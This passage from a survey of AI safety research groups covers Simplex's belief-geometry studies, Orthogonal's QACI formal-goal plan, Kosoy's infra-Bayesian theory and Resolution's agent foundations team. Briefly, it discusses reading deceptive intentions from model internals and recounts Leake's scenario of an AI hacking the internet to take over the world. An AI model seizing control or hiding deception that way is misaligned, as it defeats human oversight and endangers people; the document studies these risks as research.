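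Training rewarded the network only for predicting the next symbol, but the three extra dimensions can help it with later predictions. A difference between two histories that has no effect on the next symbol may affect the tenth. If the network discarded that difference now, it would do worse when it came to predict the tenth.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the geometry emerges most cleanly when training starts with small weights. They suggest that small weights may push a network to learn new features, while larger ones let it rely more on its random starting point. They also note that a network could encode the same information in a different shape with the same number of dimensions. The predicted shape depends on the assumption that the network updates its beliefs and reads out its predictions in a nearly linear way.

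### Beliefs in real language models

The easiest way to test the theory on a real language model is to give the model artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues, including Riechers and Shai, prompted six open language models with 20,000-letter strings generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had up to about nine billion parameters. The team designed 30 of the hidden Markov models for the study, so their output is unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data.

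The models learned to predict the letters from the prompt alone. Linear maps recovered the correct beliefs from the models' activity, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layers. The researchers also replaced the belief in the model's activity at the last ten positions with a different one. The model's predictions shifted to those the new belief implied, while a randomly chosen belief produced no such shift.

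The researchers had selected processes that the models could predict well, so the result may not hold for other processes. Even on the selected processes, the main model's predictions were typically only as accurate as those of an ideal observer who remembers the last three to five letters. A belief determines the probabilities of the next letter, so the replacement could have worked by changing those probabilities alone. The study did not show whether the models use the rest of the belief for later predictions.

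Belief states are harder to study in ordinary text because nobody can calculate the correct beliefs in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for simplex-shaped representations in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Levinson took one layer's 16,384 features, grouped those that pointed in similar directions, and checked whether each group's activity on web text formed a simplex with at least three corners. Thirteen groups looked promising.

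Features that cover neighbouring parts of one topic can also form a triangle by accident. In that case, the best single feature should predict the model's next token as well as the position in the triangle does, whereas the position should predict better if the triangle represents a real mixture of beliefs. Five of the 13 groups passed this test, either near the corners or in the interior. None of the three control groups, which Levinson built from randomly assigned features, passed.

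There were only three controls, and if the five passes had fallen at random among all 16 groups, all three controls would have failed about 29% of the time. Levinson also tried to steer the model's writing by pushing its activity towards particular corners. Four of the five groups that passed couldn't be tested this way, because their corners had no meaning clear enough to check. The fifth seemed to separate first, second and third person. Steering with it produced the intended kind of text about 42% of the time, compared with 36% for one of the random controls. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and they aren't fully independent, since Simplex provided a scholarship and computing resources.

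### Does the network use what the fit finds?

A researcher can sometimes read information from a network's activity that the network never uses. Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not tested whether their transformer used its belief states for Bayesian updating. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran a test of this kind on Simplex's original Mess3 network. Ordinary regression recovered the triangle almost perfectly. But when they altered the network's activity along the directions the regression had found, its predictions barely changed.

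They traced the problem to the way regression assigns weights. The weight on each independent direction is its covariance with the belief divided by its variance. If the activity hardly varies in some direction, the divisor is close to zero, and even a slight correlation produces an enormous weight. In this network, one direction with almost no variation carried 91.5% of the total squared weight.

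Ridge regression prevents this by penalising large weights. With a suitable penalty, the directions it found did steer the network, and the average squared error between the actual and predicted effects fell from 0.214 to about 0.002. The network therefore does use something close to the belief state, which supports Simplex's theory. However, the directions that worked gave a visibly distorted triangle, with a fitting error about 40 times larger. The fractal in the 2024 paper is probably cleaner than the representation the network uses.

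Balcells and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their interventions because they fitted the map in the other direction, from beliefs to activity, so they never divided by the tiny variances. *Beliefs in feedback*, another 2026 study, also treats linear fits as merely correlational. It tests small transformers by inserting beliefs taken from a different sequence, and its results suggest that the transformers had learned how beliefs determine the next symbol.

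### From a readable belief to a safety tool

The larger obstacle is that nobody knows what process generates human text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) raises this objection to the 2024 experiment, in which a hidden Markov model generated the entire language. A transformer that tracks beliefs in that setting may not do so in English. Shai and colleagues had already argued that a hidden Markov model can represent any collection of token sequences if allowed infinitely many states. This makes the theory very general, but it yields no testable prediction until someone identifies the states.

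They also accepted that a belief about natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model would have to compress it. Simplex's newer work suggests one way to do this. According to its job advertisement, transformers naturally break their picture of the world into parts and represent a belief about each. A joint belief about ten parts with three states each needs 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 dimensions, while ten separate beliefs need only 20. This works only to the extent that the parts are independent.

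In their 2024 proposal, the founders warned that important behaviour may depend on details of a network's design that a theory of data can't capture, that real models are not optimal predictors, and that the methods may not scale. Simplex now has a team that looks for where its framework fails. Its near-term goals include finding belief geometries in real language models without knowing the answer beforehand, and extending the theory to reinforcement learning.

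Simplex argues that its work is relevant to safety because people can't reliably monitor or control systems they don't understand. Riechers told Mahalingam that, without an understanding of a model's internal activity, "we're largely blind to the system's intentions". But the beliefs in these experiments are about what is generating a sequence of symbols. None of the experiments so far tries to identify which internal states correspond to deception, or to show that readings of those states stay accurate when a model is under pressure to hide it. Researchers would need to do both to catch a deceptive model.

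A better theory of how networks learn could also help companies build more capable networks. A reader of the July 2025 report asked Simplex whether its research might contribute more to capabilities than to safety. The question has become more pressing since the move, because Simplex leads the safety work in an Astera programme that also tries to engineer general intelligence using ideas from neuroscience. Astera says it continually assesses potential harms and carefully considers the consequences of releasing code or results.

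## Orthogonal and CORAL: Tamsin Leake, Vanessa Kosoy and the mathematics of agents

Timaeus and Simplex study existing neural networks, which Tamsin Leake thinks is the wrong place to start. When she explained Orthogonal's plan in 2023, she wrote that most methods for working on the insides of current AI systems were misguided and that publishing them did net harm.

Her own plan is to write a formal goal, an objective stated entirely in mathematics, that stays good however hard an AI pursues it. The other half of the plan is to build an AI that pursues whatever formal goal its designers give it.

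### Why the goal has to be mathematical

Leake expects that someone will eventually create a powerful agent that pursues a coherent goal. She doesn't think current systems are agents of this kind, but one could emerge from current methods without anyone being able to choose its goal. Very few goals are compatible with human survival, so she thinks humanity would probably go extinct.

She also argues that aligning current systems wouldn't prevent this. If a system were powerful enough to save the world once aligned, it would have killed everyone before anyone could align it. She concludes that designers need a new kind of system, built around a chosen goal from the start. The weakest step in her argument is the assumption that a system becomes useful and dangerous at the same level of ability. An AI could be very good at research before it could overpower anyone, and Leake herself expects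 current AI to help design the new system.

Her next premise concerns how designers specify the goal. If they find a network's internal concept of a human and tell the AI to protect whatever matches it, the AI may replace that concept with several others as it learns, or stop dividing up the world in that way. The goal would then refer to something nobody intended, or to nothing. A mathematical expression doesn't have this problem, since the trillionth digit of π, for example, is the same whatever the AI believes about it.

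Leake judges a formal goal by whether an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions if given that goal. A real AI could only approximate this, but it should behave better as it becomes more capable. She wants a goal that is safe once the AI passes some level of capability, so the designers would have to make sure the AI had passed that level before they launched it. She expects most approaches, by contrast, to work only up to some level. She thought the plan would fail in most possible futures, perhaps more than nine out of ten.

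### A file, a question and an answer

Nobody knows how to write human values as a formula. QACI, the question-answer counterfactual interval, avoids this problem by defining the goal in terms of what a particular person would write.

In Leake's illustration, a user called Cindy has her computer generate a gigabyte of random data, which she can see on her screen. This file is called the "question", but its role is to identify one moment in history. Later, Cindy saves an "answer". The AI's goal depends on what she would have saved if the first file had contained a real question. In the mathematical version by Leake and Julia Persson, a colleague at Orthogonal, that question could be "return a good scoring of actions".

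Cindy can spread her work on the problem over many intervals. Her answer can be a mathematical expression that refers to what she would write in reply to another question. If she puts her notes in that question, a hypothetical version of her starts the interval again with those notes. A long chain of these versions could work on the problem for as long as necessary, although each would receive only the notes that fit in the file.

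A formal definition can't use words like "Cindy" or "file", so it has to find the file in a mathematical model of the universe. Leake and Persson consider every universe that a certain kind of idealised quantum computer could generate. They then consider every pair of programs that could separate the file from the rest of each universe and put it back. The right pair might in effect read part of a particular laptop's memory at a particular time.

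Simpler descriptions get more weight. In the usual scheme, each extra bit of description halves the weight, so a description ten bits longer gets about a thousandth as much. Slower programs also get less weight. One way to cheat would be to put a copy of the whole file in the program, but a one-gigabyte file is eight billion bits, so the program's weight would be negligible.

Once the mathematics has located the file, it replaces the random data with the real question and follows the altered universe forward in time. It favours alterations that change the past as little as possible. It then searches the future for an answer and treats it as a formula that scores the AI's possible actions. The final score combines the results from all the candidate universes and locations according to their weights.

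The answer must also carry a signature, a long string that is hard to compute. Otherwise, a program could "find" an answer in meaningless patterns that nobody wrote. Leake and Persson want a signature that the people running the scheme can compute but that would take too much computing power for the AI or the file-reading programs. For example, computing it could require a quantum computer while the AI has access only to ordinary ones.

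### Guesses, copies and accidents

No real computer could carry out this calculation, so the AI would have to guess the result and improve its guess as it learned more about Cindy. Leake hopes that even a poor guess would make it careful, since Cindy probably doesn't want the AI to do great damage, whatever else she wants. But in Leake's story, the AI hacks the internet and takes over the world to get the data and computing power for better guesses. One reader asked why it would be careful enough while doing this, and pointed out that a technique that guaranteed such care would already have solved most of alignment. Another worried that the AI might be so unsure of its goal that it did nothing. Leake accepts that the AI might become aligned only eventually, and hopes there are ways to check its guesses before anyone releases it.

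An attacker could also copy the file somewhere else and arrange for a different answer to follow it. To prevent this, Leake and Persson's mathematics selects the match closest in time for each way of reading the world. This helps against later copies, but an attacker might create one that a different, simpler program could find. A reader of an earlier version suggested that, in a large enough universe, aliens could be faking the whole scene for every possible file. Leake was not confident that her design could withstand this either, and she suggested adding a signature, which the later mathematics includes.

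In a long chain of hypothetical Cindys, one might have an accident or drop a cup on the keyboard and save nonsense. If the chance of this is one in a million at each step, a chain of a million steps has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it. Leake's solution is to put 1,000 variations of each question to 1,000 Cindys and discard garbled answers. This protects against independent accidents, but not against a persuasive bad idea that spreads through the whole group. Leake had no answer to that problem, though she thought it unlikely.

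Some critics doubt that anyone can put morality in a formula. One wrote that their own moral judgement relied on a fuzzy sense of what mattered, which no simple mathematics could capture. QACI partly avoids this objection, because the formula only has to identify Cindy, who can use her ordinary judgement. Orthogonal argued that this is easier than defining a physical object such as a diamond, because a string of data stays the same whatever theory of physics an AI adopts. However, Cindy still has to turn her conclusions into mathematics, and the scheme assumes that she can, given enough time.

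Another reader wanted a plan that would also be useful with weaker AI. Orthogonal replied that it had changed QACI to score actions instead of whole worlds. With that change, a weaker system might give people readable advice on how to get through the dangerous period, without having to take control of anything.

Nobody yet knows how to do the second half of Leake's plan, which is to make an AI pursue an arbitrary formula. One critic thought this was the difficult part. A defender replied that finding a goal that would lead to a good future would be concrete progress even if nobody could yet give it to an AI. That is reasonable, but progress on the goal alone can't make any existing system safer.

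### Orthogonal since 2023

When Leake announced Orthogonal, she expected significant progress within "months to years". One donor commented that Orthogonal had a pretty low chance of making a difference but gave $15,000 because its ideas were unusual enough to be worth pursuing.

It is unclear whether Orthogonal is still active. If it published any research in 2025 or 2026, that work is hard to find. The text on its donation page is still almost identical to the founding announcement, including the plan to hire researchers and run a fellowship. In an undated profile, Leake describes herself as co-founder and head of research.

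Orthogonal's public silence is only weak evidence that it has stopped work. From the beginning, the group planned to be cautious about publishing anything that might help others build more capable AI, and it considered unlisted posts a reasonable default. But outsiders can't credit research they haven't seen, so a donor who wants to follow Mowshowitz's advice and fund the group should first ask Leake what it has done recently.

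### Learning in a world too big to model

Vanessa Kosoy also wants a mathematical basis for alignment, but she starts with how agents learn. In her learning-theoretic agenda, she aims to prove guarantees about their behaviour. Kosoy explained in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that she hopes researchers will eventually be able to use the theory to analyse threats from unaligned AI and prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions.

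Most existing guarantees assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes its environment correctly. A real agent is much smaller than its world, so it can't contain a complete description of that world. If all its hypotheses are false, Bayes' rule still shifts belief towards whichever fits the data best, but there is no general guarantee that acting on that belief will go well.

Other agents make the problem worse. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy comes from a certain class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to the class. If Bob uses a strategy outside the class, Alice's assumption is false. An AI that interacts with people, or other AIs like itself, can easily be in Alice's position.

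Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, she explained that it borrows from imprecise probability theory, which had mainly interested decision theorists and economists. An imprecise belief is a set Ψ of probability distributions. The agent values a payoff *f* at the lowest expected value that any distribution *μ* in the set gives it:

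*E*_Ψ[*f*] = min over *μ* in Ψ of *E*_*μ*[*f*]

Suppose the agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.3 at worst, so the agent prefers a sure 0.4. A Bayesian who considers every value in the range equally likely values the bet at 0.45 and takes it. The infra-Bayesian agent values a bet that pays 1 on tails at 0.4, the lowest probability of tails. It values the two bets together at 1, because one of them always pays. No single probability distribution could produce the values 0.3, 0.4 and 1 for these bets.

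The Bayesian's choice is sensible if the coin has a fixed bias and the prior is reasonable. It is riskier if someone controls the coin and knows how the agent bets. That person could set the probability of heads to 0.6 when the stakes are low and 0.3 when they are high, so the agent's past experience would be misleading.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car. Physics and common habits make other cars partly predictable, but each driver has quirks that the AI can't model. A hypothesis can specify the predictable part and allow any behaviour consistent with it.

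### What Kosoy and Appel have proved

In this theory, an agent that knows which hypothesis is true and plans for the worst case can guarantee itself a certain reward. Regret is the difference between that reward and what a learner earns when it has to find out which hypothesis is true. The term has a different meaning in Timaeus's work on reinforcement learning.

One of Appel and Kosoy's theorems covers an environment with *S* states in which an agent has *A* possible actions and plays *T* episodes of *H* steps. Each hypothesis allows a set of possible results for each action, and the environment can choose among them in response to everything that has happened so far. If rewards satisfy a condition that keeps an episode's total on a scale of about 1, there is an algorithm whose total regret is at most about

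*H*√(*S*³*AT*)

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the average falls about tenfold, compared with about 4.6-fold for the best earlier bound.

The algorithm forms its predictions through an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions are far from what the hypothesis allows. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor with a true hypothesis can't keep profiting forever, so the predictions must move towards what that hypothesis allows. Kosoy and Appel announced the result in *New Paper*, where they compared the algorithm to Garrabrant induction, a similar method for reasoning about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. They took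 the connection as a sign that they were on the right track.

The guarantee is still weak in practice. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, the formula gives an average regret of 0.1 only after about 50 million episodes, if we ignore the hidden factors. The algorithm may do better than its bound, but it is too slow to run on large problems.

Kosoy and Pathak began to address the speed problem in October 2026. They studied a simpler setting in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and observes an outcome. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that limits the average outcome of each option. The learner keeps a range of average outcomes that seem possible, chooses the option with the best worst case, and expands the range if the results fall outside it. Kosoy and Pathak proved that a version of this method runs in a reasonable time (polynomial in the size of the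 problem) and that its regret grows roughly as √*T*, about as slowly as possible. They also proved that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for them.

If slightly harder versions of such a simple problem are intractable, agents in the real world must rely on some special structure in their environment. Kosoy's group is looking for that structure in how complex regularities are built from simpler ones.

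These theorems are still some distance from solving alignment. Both papers assume that the learner already knows the correct reward function, while much of alignment is about getting an AI to pursue the right one. Appel and Kosoy's theorem also assumes that the agent can start again after every episode, but a powerful AI could make a mistake that nobody can undo. Kosoy's agenda includes such "traps", and she has a candidate for a full alignment method, Physicalist Superimitation, but the guarantees in these two papers don't cover either.

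### Is it sensible to plan for the worst?

The most common objection is that nobody makes decisions this way. In the worst case, a person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but planning every action around that possibility would be foolish.

Defenders reply that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many hypotheses and considers the worst case only within each one. One hypothesis might be that strokes are rare. The agent can learn this from experience and plan accordingly. It assumes the worst only about things it can't learn to predict. The purpose of this caution is to guarantee that if a hypothesis is true, an agent that has learned it will get at least as much reward as it would in the worst case the hypothesis allows.

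This answers the stroke example, but some critics suspect that a useful hypothesis about the real world would still need an impossible amount of detail. The theory's defenders assume that the world has simple regularities that an agent can use without understanding everything else. This is much weaker than assuming that the agent has a complete model of the world, but nobody has shown that those regularities are enough for an AI to be both useful and safe.

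### CORAL's present state

CORAL is active. Kosoy lists new papers from 2024 and 2025, and the paper with Pathak followed in October 2026. She is also a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, and her thesis research is the same as her work for CORAL.

MIRI no longer funds the group, but the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports Kosoy's work through its Safeguarded AI programme. Kosoy is employed by ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit that works mainly on AI policy. ALTER (2024) reported that Ashgro, which also hosts Orthogonal, held the ARIA contract. In its mid-year update, ALTER (2026) wrote that CORAL was now largely separate from it and had funding from ARIA, the UK AI Security Institute and Open Philanthropy until about the end of 2027.

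In an undated appeal for money to hire a third researcher, Kosoy wrote that CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The appeal raised nothing, but the group seems to have found another researcher anyway, since Vinayak Pathak lists CORAL as his affiliation on the 2026 paper.

### Agent foundations at Resolution

Resolution, the larger nonprofit that Timaeus's leaders co-founded, now has an agent foundations team too. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen named its first members as himself, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and Scott Garrabrant, after whom Garrabrant induction is named. They plan to continue in the tradition of MIRI's former team and want to build on infra-Bayesianism, among other work. Their first projects concern how minds form concepts, when an agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory.

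Gillen argues that most engineers can reason precisely about situations they haven't yet seen, and that AI researchers need a theory that lets them do the same before they build artificial superintelligence (ASI). But he writes that the team's work, like most AI safety research, is "unlikely to be very useful if ASI is developed soon". He generally considers delaying or stopping the race to build ASI more important.

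The team joined Resolution partly to use AI to speed up its research, although Gillen isn't sure how much this will help. He had worried that Resolution's focus on automating alignment research might also make AI more capable and leave less time to solve the problem. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid work that does this, but he added that joining did not mean the team endorsed everything else Resolution does.
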